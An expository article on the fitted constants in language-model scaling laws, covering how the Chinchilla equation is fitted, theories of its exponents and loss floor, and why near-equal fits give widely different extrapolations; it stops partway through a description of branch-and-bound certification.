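# Fitted constants in AI scaling laws: how to justify, report and flag them when extrapolating

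## What fitted constants are and how a scaling law uses them

A scaling law is an equation that relates a machine-learning model's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Developers train a series of small models, fit the equation to the results, and use it to estimate how a far more expensive model will perform before they pay for it. They choose the equation's form, but most of the numbers in it, called fitted constants, come from matching that form to the small runs. Few of these constants have a theoretical derivation. Forecasts of AI progress still rely on them, along with other constants set by judgement. It therefore matters how far these constants hold outside the data that produced them, and what their users disclose about them.

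### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

The scaling laws discussed here describe language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. The loss, L, measures how badly a model does this. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large text and measured in nats. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

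Three more symbols describe the training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens in the training data. C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP).

Compute follows from the other two. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked this out by counting. To process one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice that, or 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes

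C ≈ 6ND.

The 6ND count leaves out some smaller computations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did a fuller count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

### The standard equation and its five constants

Hoffmann and colleagues also proposed the equation that much later work uses or extends:

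L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

It is often called "Chinchilla", after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) calls it "arguably the most popular" choice for fitting scaling laws. The values below come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which re-estimated them from data points in a chart that Hoffmann and colleagues published.

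| Constant | Name | 2024 value | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | floor (irreducible loss) | 1.8172 | loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data |
| A | coefficient of the size term | 482.01 | sets how large the penalty for a finite model is |
| α | exponent of the size term | 0.3478 | sets how fast that penalty shrinks as N grows |
| B | coefficient of the data term | 2085.43 | sets how large the penalty for finite training data is |
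| β | exponent of the data term | 0.3658 | sets how fast that penalty shrinks as D grows |

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the floor as the entropy of natural text. A sentence can usually continue in more than one way, so even an ideal predictor would sometimes give the next token a low probability. The other two terms are the loss added by a real model's finite size and finite training text. With α at 0.3478, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size term by 21% and multiplying the number by ten cuts it by 55%, but neither changes the floor.

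The coefficients A and B are less informative than they look. A is the size penalty for a model with one parameter, which is far smaller than any model people train. The values also depend on the units. B is 2085.43 in the table, but it would be 1.06 if tokens were counted in billions, and the predictions would be the same. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier noted that the scale constants in their own equations depend on how text is split into tokens, and so have no "fundamental meaning".

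### How researchers fit the constants

Fitting starts with training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and recorded the final loss of each. The next step is to choose a way to measure the error between the equation's predictions and those losses, and find the five numbers that minimize it.

The usual measure of error is the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed loss for each run. This difference is close to the percentage error, so a 1% miss counts the same for a weak model with a loss of 4 as for a strong one with a loss of 2. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also gives practical reasons for using logarithms. They keep the arithmetic stable when the terms of the equation span many orders of magnitude. Searching over the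 logarithms of E, A and B also guarantees that all three stay positive, as they must to be physically meaningful.

Each difference then passes through the Huber loss, a penalty that limits the pull of outliers. For a difference r and a threshold δ, the penalty is

r²/2 when |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) when |r| > δ.

The penalty grows with the square of the miss up to a threshold δ, as in ordinary least squares, and only in proportion to the miss beyond it. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, so the penalty is proportional for misses of more than about 0.1%. A run that is 5% off then weighs about five times as much as a run that is 1% off, instead of 25 times as much under squaring. They chose this value by trial, after finding that larger thresholds made the fit follow the low-compute runs too closely and predict larger, held-out runs poorly.

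Researchers have to search for the best five numbers because no formula gives them directly. A standard optimisation routine (L-BFGS) starts from a guess and adjusts it until the total penalty stops falling, but it can stop at values that are not the best overall. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran it from every point of a grid with five starting values for each exponent, five for log E, and six each for log A and log B. They kept the best result from the 4,500 starts. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe the limits and density of this grid as "entirely heuristic". Researchers commonly estimate error margins for the constants with the bootstrap, which means refitting the equation to many random resamples of the runs and seeing how much each constant moves.

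### One prediction, worked through

Take a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and put the 2024 constants into the equation:

- floor: 1.8172
- size term: 482.01 / (7 × 10^10)^0.3478 ≈ 482.01 / 5,915 ≈ 0.0815
- data term: 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658 ≈ 2085.43 / 27,737 ≈ 0.0752
- predicted loss: about 1.97 nats

The floor makes up about 92% of the predicted loss. Further scaling can remove only the remaining 0.157 nats, and does so slowly. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens would take a hundred times the compute and lower the predicted loss to about 1.89.

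An error of 0.03 in the loss floor is less than 2% of the floor's value, but about a fifth of the loss that further scaling could still remove. A predicted loss within 2% of the real one is therefore weak evidence that the exponents are right.

### Splitting a compute budget

Before every large run, developers have to decide how to split a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. They can also use the equation to make this choice. The split with the lowest predicted loss is the compute-optimal allocation.

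Fix C. Every extra parameter now costs tokens, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the standard equation leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6/C)^β·N^β

The second term falls as N grows and the third rises. The minimum lies where the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying through by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At the best split, in other words, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that there is exactly one such point for any budget. Putting D = C/(6N) back in and solving for N gives

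N_opt = G·(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The optimal number of tokens grows as C^b, where b = α/(α+β) = 1 − a. The resource whose penalty shrinks more slowly gets the larger share of any growth in compute.

With the 2024 constants, a = 0.3658/0.7136 ≈ 0.513, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the tokens. For the worked example's budget of 5.9 × 10^23 operations, the formula gives roughly 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla's actual figures. The exponent affects this split considerably. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the earlier results of Kaplan and colleagues implied 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for the same tenfold increase.

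E does not appear in the allocation formula, and A and B affect it only through G, the starting level. Deciding how to divide future budgets therefore depends mainly on the two exponents, while predicting the loss of a very large model depends mostly on the floor, E. The same fit can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. However, the fit estimates all five constants together, so an error in E also makes the exponents less accurate.

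### Derived, measured, fitted and assumed constants

The numbers in these equations are justified in different ways. The 6 in C ≈ 6ND is a *derived* constant, which comes from counting operations in a known design, and anyone can check it by counting more carefully. The derivation also shows where the constant would fail, for instance in a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

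Some constants can be *measured separately* from the loss curve. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained models on artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. A table of probabilities generates these sequences, and the loss floor is the entropy of that table, which can be calculated before any training. Ordinary text comes with no such table, so its floor can't be calculated this way. For the artificial sequences, the data exponent can also be derived for a learner that just counts which token follows which. Its loss above the floor shrinks as 1/D, so the exponent is 1.

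For real language models, all five constants of the standard equation are *fitted*. The evidence for them is their match to a particular set of training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues cited theoretical results that suggest an exponent of about 1/2 in both terms, but their fit gave 0.34 and 0.28, and they used the fitted values.

An *assumed* constant is one that somebody set by judgement or convention, such as the Huber threshold. Some are easy to miss because they never appear as numbers. The 2020 equations of Kaplan and colleagues have no floor term, which amounts to assuming that E is zero, although they note in the same paper that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the floor out can make an exponent look less than half as large as it is. The standard equation also adds the size and data terms without raising their sum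 to a further power, as some newer versions do, so it in effect fixes that power at 1. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) fitted the power in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* and got 0.41.

A fitted constant can also become an assumed one when it is reused. The ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter came from the Chinchilla fits. If another team adopts it for a different data set and architecture without refitting, it is an assumed constant for that team, however good the original fit was. An assumed constant that its users intend to replace once better evidence exists is a placeholder. Using a placeholder is fine in itself, but readers need to be able to tell it from a number that the data support.

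### Why a good fit does not by itself support a forecast

The worked prediction above was already an extrapolation. The largest model in the Chinchilla data had 16 billion parameters, and the longest run used about 500 billion tokens. The example has more than four times as many parameters and nearly three times as many tokens. Forecasts of future systems extrapolate much further.

One difficulty is that the floor must be estimated from runs whose losses are well above it. For a model with 100 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens, the 2024 constants predict a loss of 3.20, of which the floor is 57%. At the size of Chinchilla, the floor is 92% of the predicted loss. Although the floor makes up most of the forecast, no run measures it separately, so it has to be inferred from how the curve bends. Mlodozeniec and Frei also show that different sets of constants can match the same runs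 almost equally well but give different predictions at larger scale.

Errors in the exponents also have a larger effect further from the data. If the fitted curve is exactly right at the edge of the data but α is off by 0.02, the size term is wrong by about 5% at ten times that model size and by about 15% at a thousand times. More generally, Zhao and Ren say that uncertainty in an exponent widens the forecast with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs. They add that this calculation assumes the equation's shape is correct.

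A power law may be the wrong shape for the data. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best loss attainable at each compute budget followed a slight curve on logarithmic axes, where a pure power law would give a straight line. Projections from their smallest runs therefore differed from those from their largest. They did not account for the curvature in their analysis, but noted that it could mean even smaller models are best at large budgets.

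In a recent example, Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the standard equation to small models and held back one with 1.7 billion parameters, less than twice the size of the next largest. The equation fit the middle of the range satisfactorily but the extremes poorly, and its typical error on the held-back model was 0.0174 nats. The version with the extra power reduced that error to 0.0056 nats. It also lowered the fitted floor from 1.42 to 1.03. The choice of equation changed the error at 1.7 billion parameters by about a hundredth of a nat, but it would shift a forecast near the floor by almost 0.4 nats.

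A scaling law with the right equation and constants still describes only the kind of training that produced it. Zhao's monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as regularities of one controlled family of experiments. A trend that has held over several orders of magnitude can fail when, for example, developers run out of high-quality text or change the length of text that the model reads at once, and more runs of the old kind would not reveal this in advance.

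Zhao advises holding back some budgets, or fitting the small runs and then checking a larger one, to see whether the remaining errors look like noise. Ajroldi and colleagues found errors that did not. Under the standard equation, the errors rose with the amount of data for small models and fell for large ones, a sign that the equation's two terms do not simply add. Such a test supports a law over the range it covers. Ajroldi and colleagues report success over roughly a factor of ten and say it remains unclear whether such laws hold at substantially larger scales.

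## Theory: can the constants be derived?

Unlike a good fit, a derivation could give the exponent before anyone trains a series of models and show under what conditions the power law should end. Most existing derivations explain why the loss follows a power law but don't predict the exponent, which still has to be measured. One theory from 2026 predicts the data exponent for two collections of English text, but only for small models and short contexts. Nobody has derived the loss floor for ordinary text.

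### Exponents of 1 and 1/2

The simplest derivation needs no information about the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) considers a model of fixed size trained on more and more examples. As the number of examples D grows, the model's predictions approach a limit. The variance due to the particular choice of training examples shrinks as 1/D, and so does the gap between the loss and its limit, so the data exponent β is 1. A similar argument shows that when the data set is fixed and the network gets wider, the gap shrinks as 1/width. The number of parameters in a deep network grows as the square of its width, so the size exponent α is 1/2.

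Theory predicts these exponents in advance, and Bahri and colleagues matched them in experiments across a range of data sets, architectures and loss functions. But the conditions were extreme. They tested the data exponent on networks of about 1,000 parameters with far more data than parameters, and the width exponent on very wide networks with about 100 examples. Developers of language models usually increase size and data together, so neither becomes plentiful enough to stop mattering. Villalobos (2023) notes in *Scaling laws literature review* that earlier theory often predicted data exponents of 1 or 1/2, whereas measured ones are usually below 1/2.

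### Exponents from the dimension of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derived smaller exponents from the geometry of the data. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of those ways is the intrinsic dimension, d, and the surface on which the data lie is the data manifold.

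Suppose a model divides this d-dimensional region into small cells of side s and fits a simple function inside each. The derivation then runs as follows:

- Filling the region takes about s^(−d) cells. If each parameter serves one cell, then N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d).
- A linear function fitted to a smooth target inside a cell is off by an amount proportional to s².
- The loss above the floor grows with the square of that error, so it is proportional to s⁴.
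- Substituting for s gives a loss above the floor proportional to N^(−4/d), so α ≈ 4/d.

The 4 in the exponent 4/d depends on the assumptions. A model that fits only a constant in each cell would have an exponent of 2/d. Zhao and Ren give a more general version in which the exponent also depends on how smooth the target is and how efficiently the network reuses its parameters.

The formula predicts a value only if somebody can measure d without using α. Otherwise, Sharma and Kaplan call the theory "tautological" for real data. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the network's internal activations. For a controlled test, they built random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 active inputs and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. The measured d was close to 4/α throughout. When they replaced the squared error with the error raised to another power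 p, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, again as predicted. This is good evidence that the mechanism works where its assumptions hold.

It is much weaker for language. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of about 0.076 for language models, which implies a d of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured a d of at least 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, for which the formula gives at most 0.044. They had argued that 4/d is only a lower limit on α, because a target with special structure is easier to learn, so the result does not contradict the theory. But they had hoped that α would equal 4/d. Their method of measuring d is also unreliable above about 20, where it usually underestimates d.

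The comparison looks worse with newer constants. The exponent of 0.076 came from an equation without a floor. With the 2024 Chinchilla value of 0.348, 4/α is only 11.5. The lower limit of 0.044 still holds, but it is little help in determining whether the exponent is 0.08 or 0.35.

Bahri and colleagues extended the geometric argument to the data exponent. It again worked for teacher and student networks, but they describe the relationship on standard image data sets as "less clear". Barkeshli and colleagues raise the more basic objection that text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious manifold.

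### Exponents from the frequency of skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives a power law from how often different skills are needed, rather than from geometry. It assumes that predicting text takes many separate facts and skills, that a model either has or lacks each one, and that models learn the most useful ones first. If the k-th skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then the loss of a model that has learned the first n skills exceeds the floor by an amount proportional to n^(−α).

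Two more assumptions turn this into a scaling law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the size exponent is α. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the data exponent is

β = α/(α+1).

The theory fixes the relation between the two exponents but not α itself, which has to come from the frequencies of the skills. That relation can be checked against published fits. In the original Chinchilla fit, α = 0.34 implies β = 0.25, which is fairly close to the fitted value of 0.28. In the 2024 re-estimate, α = 0.348 implies β = 0.26, which is much further from the fitted value of 0.366.

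Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly, about as predicted.

For real text they used Pythia, a public suite of language models of different sizes trained on the same data. They evaluated seven models, and the loss of the six smallest fell with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest, which did not fit the trend. The frequencies of skills should then fall with a slope of −1.083. To measure them, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more.

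That is a weak test, because a slope of −1.24 with an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both 0.083 and the much larger Chinchilla exponent. Michaud and colleagues call the measurement "quite imprecise" and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than in one jump.

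Later work has filled in parts of the argument. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law distribution of skills that Michaud and colleagues had assumed. In its model, however, networks learn the skills gradually and in parallel. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank, and derives a scaling law from the growth of vocabulary and entropy. It leaves the numerical values of the exponents to future work. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) obtained formulas for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before. Their curves closely matched experiments on two text collections, but they still describe first-principles explanations as "limited even in simple settings".

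### Power laws without power laws in the data

The frequency theories trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. Their artificial sequences included random walks on a graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. The losses of small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) trained on these walks followed a power law, although neither the frequencies of the nodes nor the transitions between them do. A power law fitted the losses with about a seventh of the squared error of an exponential curve when model size varied, and about a twenty-fourth when the amount of data varied. Fitting better than an exponential does not prove that the curve is a power law, but the fits were about as good as those for real language.

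The walks also show that a derivation for one learner may be of little use for another. The transformers' data exponent averaged 0.75, compared with 1 for a learner that only counts transitions.

Barkeshli and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic language data: sequences drawn from a table of word-pair frequencies (bigrams), text generated by one-layer and two-layer language models, and real web text.

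| Training data | Estimated floor (nats) | Mean size exponent α | Mean data exponent β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bigram sequences | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer model | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer model | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The size exponent halves between bigrams and real text, with almost all of the drop in the first step. The data exponent changes less. The exponents clearly depend on the structure of the data, but these are measurements without a formula, so nobody could use them to calculate the exponent for a new data set.

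### A data exponent predicted from text statistics

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers such a formula, which depends on how much of the preceding text a model can use.

- Tokens further apart are less correlated. The strength of the correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−κ).
- Correlations estimated from D tokens contain random noise of about 1/√D. A model can learn only from correlations that stand out from this noise, which limits it to distances up to about D^(1/(2κ)).
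- Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token less uncertain. With n previous tokens, the remaining uncertainty approaches its limit as n^(−γ).
- Putting the usable distance in place of n gives a loss above the floor that falls as D^(−γ/(2κ)), so β = γ/(2κ).

They measured γ and κ for two collections of text. For TinyStories, short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ was 0.325 and κ was 0.88, which gives a predicted β of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265 and κ was 0.94, which gives 0.141 ± 0.025. They then trained models on different amounts of each collection and measured β. Its 95% interval overlapped the prediction in fits to up to 10 of the first 12 points of the TinyStories curve, and in fits to all 8 points for WikiText.

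This is the best case so far of theory predicting an exponent for real text. The formula can replace a series of training runs, but not all training, because counting how often each long context occurs is infeasible. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of a model already trained on the same text. They fitted γ to the total loss, although their equation describes only the loss above a floor, so a sizeable floor would change the result.

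The tested range is also narrow. The models in these experiments could benefit from only a few tens of tokens of context, while current models read 100,000 or more and train on trillions. The WikiText correlations already follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. The theory also covers only the data exponent. It assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context it can detect, an assumption that Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for shallow networks.

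### Is the floor the entropy of text?

All these theories concern the loss above the floor and take the floor as given. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed reading the floor, E, as the entropy of text. That is reasonable as a definition, since a perfect model's loss would equal that entropy.

This is hard to check. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that you can't tell from a corpus and a model's loss on it how much of the loss is entropy and how much is excess. Finding out would require asking people which continuations are plausible. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generating process to calculate it from.

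*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly as the text gets longer. Independent estimates therefore also leave open whether the observed trend is the long-run one or an effect of limited length.

The fitted floor depends on the experiment. Barkeshli and colleagues got 3.18 nats for their web text in one set-up and 2.80 in another, with the same tokenizer. The second set-up used models that read 100 tokens at a time instead of 50, and a different fitting equation. Part of this gap is expected because, as Cagnetta and colleagues explain, a model that sees only n tokens cannot get its loss below the uncertainty that remains after n tokens, which falls as n grows. But the entropy of the text itself could not depend on the model's context length or the fitting equation, so the fitted E is better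 read as the loss that one kind of model appears to be approaching on one kind of text.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated the entropy of language without fitting a floor. Their trends for compute and data would contradict each other beyond a certain scale, and they conjectured that the loss where the trends cross, about 1.7 nats per token, roughly equals the entropy. That is close to the 2024 Chinchilla floor of 1.82, but the agreement means little because the two estimates come from different text and tokenizers. The crossing also depends on how quickly data should grow with compute, an estimate that Hoffmann and colleagues later revised.

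### What happens without a floor

The Pythia analysis of Michaud and colleagues shows how much omitting the floor can matter. Their theoretical equation contains a floor, but they fitted an exponent of 0.083 without one. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the same six models with a floor, the exponent nearly doubled and the squared error fell by almost a factor of ten.

On logarithmic axes, a loss that approaches a floor traces a curve that flattens out. A power law without a floor is a straight line, so it can fit that curve only with a shallower slope, which means a smaller exponent. With no floor and an exponent of 0.083, halving the loss takes about 4,000 times as many parameters. With a floor and an exponent of 0.16, it takes about 76 times as many, but this halves only the part of the loss above the floor. Leaving out the floor therefore makes progress look slower but unlimited.

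The choice of floor affects predictions far from the data more than anything else in the equation. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a trend without a floor, in which the loss falls as C^(−0.05). The table compares this trend with the equation of Hoffmann and colleagues, using the 2024 constants and the best split between parameters and data at each compute budget.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss without a floor | Loss with a floor |
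| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 2.31 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.96 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.88 |
| 10^28 | 1.05 | 1.84 |
| 10^30 | 0.83 | 1.83 |

Because the text and tokenizers differ, only the shapes of the curves are really comparable. The curves are close at 10^21 operations and far apart by 10^28. A model with a loss of 1.05 would typically give the right token a probability of 35%, compared with 16% at a loss of 1.84.

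Kaplan and colleagues did not propose extending the trend to 10^28 operations. They estimated that the trend would break down at or before 10^4 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla's training budget was already about two-thirds of that.

### Does a fitted constant need a derivation?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, make a good case that a bare regularity is enough for some purposes. The claim that loss falls as a power of compute is testable, since the loss of the next model either fits or does not. It is also useful. Engineers can compare designs on small models and calculate how to divide a budget, and neither task requires knowing why the power law holds. (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that the regularity is uninteresting by itself, because people care about abilities and not about loss.)

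History supports this view. Theory offered exponents of 1 and 1/2, and developers who relied on them would have done worse than those who fitted the curve. Barkeshli and colleagues go further. They note that the standard equation has no strong theoretical basis, and recommend replacing it with a small neural network trained to predict the loss. On the Chinchilla data, this cut the error on held-out runs by nearly half. But they use the network only between the smallest and largest values in the data, where a good fit is enough, whereas a forecast has to go beyond that range.

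One reason to look for a mechanism is that a fitted exponent contains no information about where the power law ends. Zhao and Ren describe the power law as the middle part of a longer curve, which starts on a plateau where the model does little better than guess and ends at the floor. Villalobos lists a 2022 finding by Caballero and colleagues that breaks in a trend can't easily be predicted from smaller runs. Falsifiability doesn't help predict these breaks, because the test comes only after somebody has paid for the larger model.

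A derivation can at least identify what would end the trend. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that a data manifold may be thin in some directions, so only very large models can use them. The dimension would then rise at some scale and the exponent would fall. Under the more specific theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the data exponent should stop holding once the useful distance reaches the length of text the model reads. With the TinyStories value of κ, ten times the data multiplies that distance by about 3.7, so a developer could estimate how near the limit is.

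Defenders of the bare regularity can reply that no existing theory gives such a limit for a large language model. Sharma and Kaplan predict that the logarithm of the largest model on the trend grows in proportion to d, but they do not derive the constant of proportionality. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) finds it unclear how the theoretical models carry over to large language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three explanations for the regime in which either model size or data is the bottleneck. All of them predict a power law, so a good fit does not show which is right, and the power law may stop holding at a different scale under each.

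This reply is correct about the present state of theory, but it does not make a long extrapolation any safer. An exponent that has not been derived from theory is acceptable for planning a run somewhat larger than the last one, because any mistake will soon be visible in the result. For a forecast across several orders of magnitude, the lack of a known mechanism is an additional source of error that the usual error margins leave out. Barkeshli and colleagues found that their fitted constants were sensitive to the range of runs they included, and their bootstrap intervals did not reflect this.

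Anyone who needs a number for the floor has to use a placeholder. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a "working" floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, extrapolated from the losses of public models. The lowest loss among its reference models in the same setting was 0.638, achieved by Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the study varies the assumed floor between these two values. The best model could still improve by 0.044 bits per byte if the floor is at the lower value, but not at all if it is at the higher one. Apart from sampling error, the true floor for that text can't be higher than a loss a model has already reached, but the training runs don't set a lower limit on it.

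## Simulation and mathematical analysis: do the data determine the constants?

Suppose a team measures compute, x, in multiples of its smallest training run and compares two possible curves for the loss:

- low floor: 1.5 + 1.5·x^(−0.1)
- high floor: 1.9 + 1.1·x^(−0.152)

| Compute, x | Low-floor curve | High-floor curve | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 2.691 | 2.675 | 0.016 |
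| 100 | 2.446 | 2.446 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 2.252 | 2.285 | 0.033 |
| 30,000 | 2.035 | 2.130 | 0.095 |

Between x = 1 and x = 100, the curves differ by at most 0.017. In the experiments that Czech and colleagues examined, real losses scatter around a fitted curve by roughly 0.01 to 0.05, so a researcher could not reliably tell the two curves apart from a modest number of runs in this range. At x = 30,000, which is 300 times the largest run, the curves differ by about 0.09. The low-floor curve reaches a loss of 2.13 with about a fifth of the compute that the high-floor curve needs. At about x = 550,000 it reaches a loss of 1.9, which the high-floor curve never reaches.

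The two curves agree because a lower floor and a smaller exponent offset each other. Write t for ln x. The loss above the floor is then A·e^(−αt), which falls with a slope of αA·e^(−αt). The slope itself shrinks at a rate of α²A·e^(−αt), which is the bend of the curve. It follows that

α = bend / slope, and E = loss − slope / α.

At x = 10, the two slopes are 0.119 and 0.118, too close for any small experiment to distinguish. The bends are 0.012 and 0.018. Researchers therefore have to measure the bend from training runs before they can determine the exponent, which they need to determine the floor. The bend is the smallest of the three effects and the hardest to measure.

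Statisticians call a constant identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data from a given experiment would determine its value. The constants of the two curves are identifiable because the curves differ slightly, but in practice the data constrain them only weakly. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) connects this to a problem in numerical analysis that goes back to the 1950s. A power of x is an exponential function of ln x, and separating a sum of exponentials over a narrow range is unstable. The paper suggests training over a wider range of model sizes or using an equation with fewer constants. A simpler equation gives steadier estimates, but it assumes that whatever it leaves out has no effect.

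Zhao and Ren likewise note that the uncertainty from estimating the floor is tied to the errors in the coefficient and the exponent. In real training runs, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that after extensive tuning, models with as few as 4 million parameters followed a scaling law, but extrapolating the loss compounded small errors.

### Near-optimal fits

Mlodozeniec and Frei asked how much predictions can differ among all the sets of constants that fit the data almost as well as the best set. They call the existence of many such sets the Rashomon effect, a name the statistician Leo Breiman took from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

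Their first demonstration uses synthetic data: ten losses at budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, with 2% random noise. They fitted a floor, a coefficient and an exponent, running the optimizer from two starting points. The two fits had fitting errors (the average penalty over all runs) within 0.12% of each other. Yet at 300 times the largest training budget, they differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. A better optimizer would not have resolved this disagreement, because the better fit was already within 0.02% of the lowest possible error.

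Mlodozeniec and Frei designed these data to be ambiguous, so the factor of 74.6 shows only what can happen. They therefore examined four collections of real training runs: 123 from Chinchilla, 133 from Meta's Llama 3, 149 from Apple researchers, and 81 from Delphi, an open set of models from the Marin Project. They fitted the standard five-constant equation to each collection in the standard way, from 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other sets of constants that fitted *at least as well* as the set the procedure returned, and compared the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training budget. These differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in compute, depending on the collection.

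Part of that range comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, so in some cases many other fits could match or beat them. More starting points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 data, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125. The results on real data are therefore strong evidence against trusting whichever fit the standard procedure returns, but weaker evidence about how much ambiguity a perfect optimizer would leave. Mlodozeniec and Frei also found the extreme predictions by local search, which can miss more extreme ones, so the full ranges are at least as wide as those they found.

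A large difference in compute can also correspond to a small difference in loss. Under the 2024 Chinchilla constants, going from 10^24 to 10^26 operations lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.08 nats, so two fits that disagree by a factor of a hundred in compute may disagree by less than a tenth of a nat in loss. That disagreement is tolerable if the goal is only to predict the next model's loss, but it is a serious problem for forecasting the date when models will reach a given loss, because that requires converting the loss back into compute.

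### How to certify a fit and bound its predictions

An ordinary optimizer reports the best constants it found, but not how much better an undiscovered set could be. Mlodozeniec and Frei solve this with branch and bound, a method that eliminates whole regions of possible constants at once. For a law with one input it works as follows:

1. Rewrite the equation as L = E + K·r^s. Here K is the size of the power-law term at the smallest run, r is e^(−α), and s is the logarithm of x divided by its smallest value. Since s is never negative for a training run, raising E, K or r can never lower a predicted loss.
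2. Take a box, meaning a range for each of the three constants. Setting all three to their lowest values gives the lowest prediction in the box for every run, and setting them to their highest values gives the highest.
3. Compare each measured loss with this range of predictions. If it lies outside, every set of constants in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer end. Averaging the penalties for these unavoidable misses gives a lower limit on the fitting error anywhere in the box.
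4. Discard the box if this limit is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise cut the box in half and repeat.
5. Stop when the best fit found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest limit among the remaining boxes.

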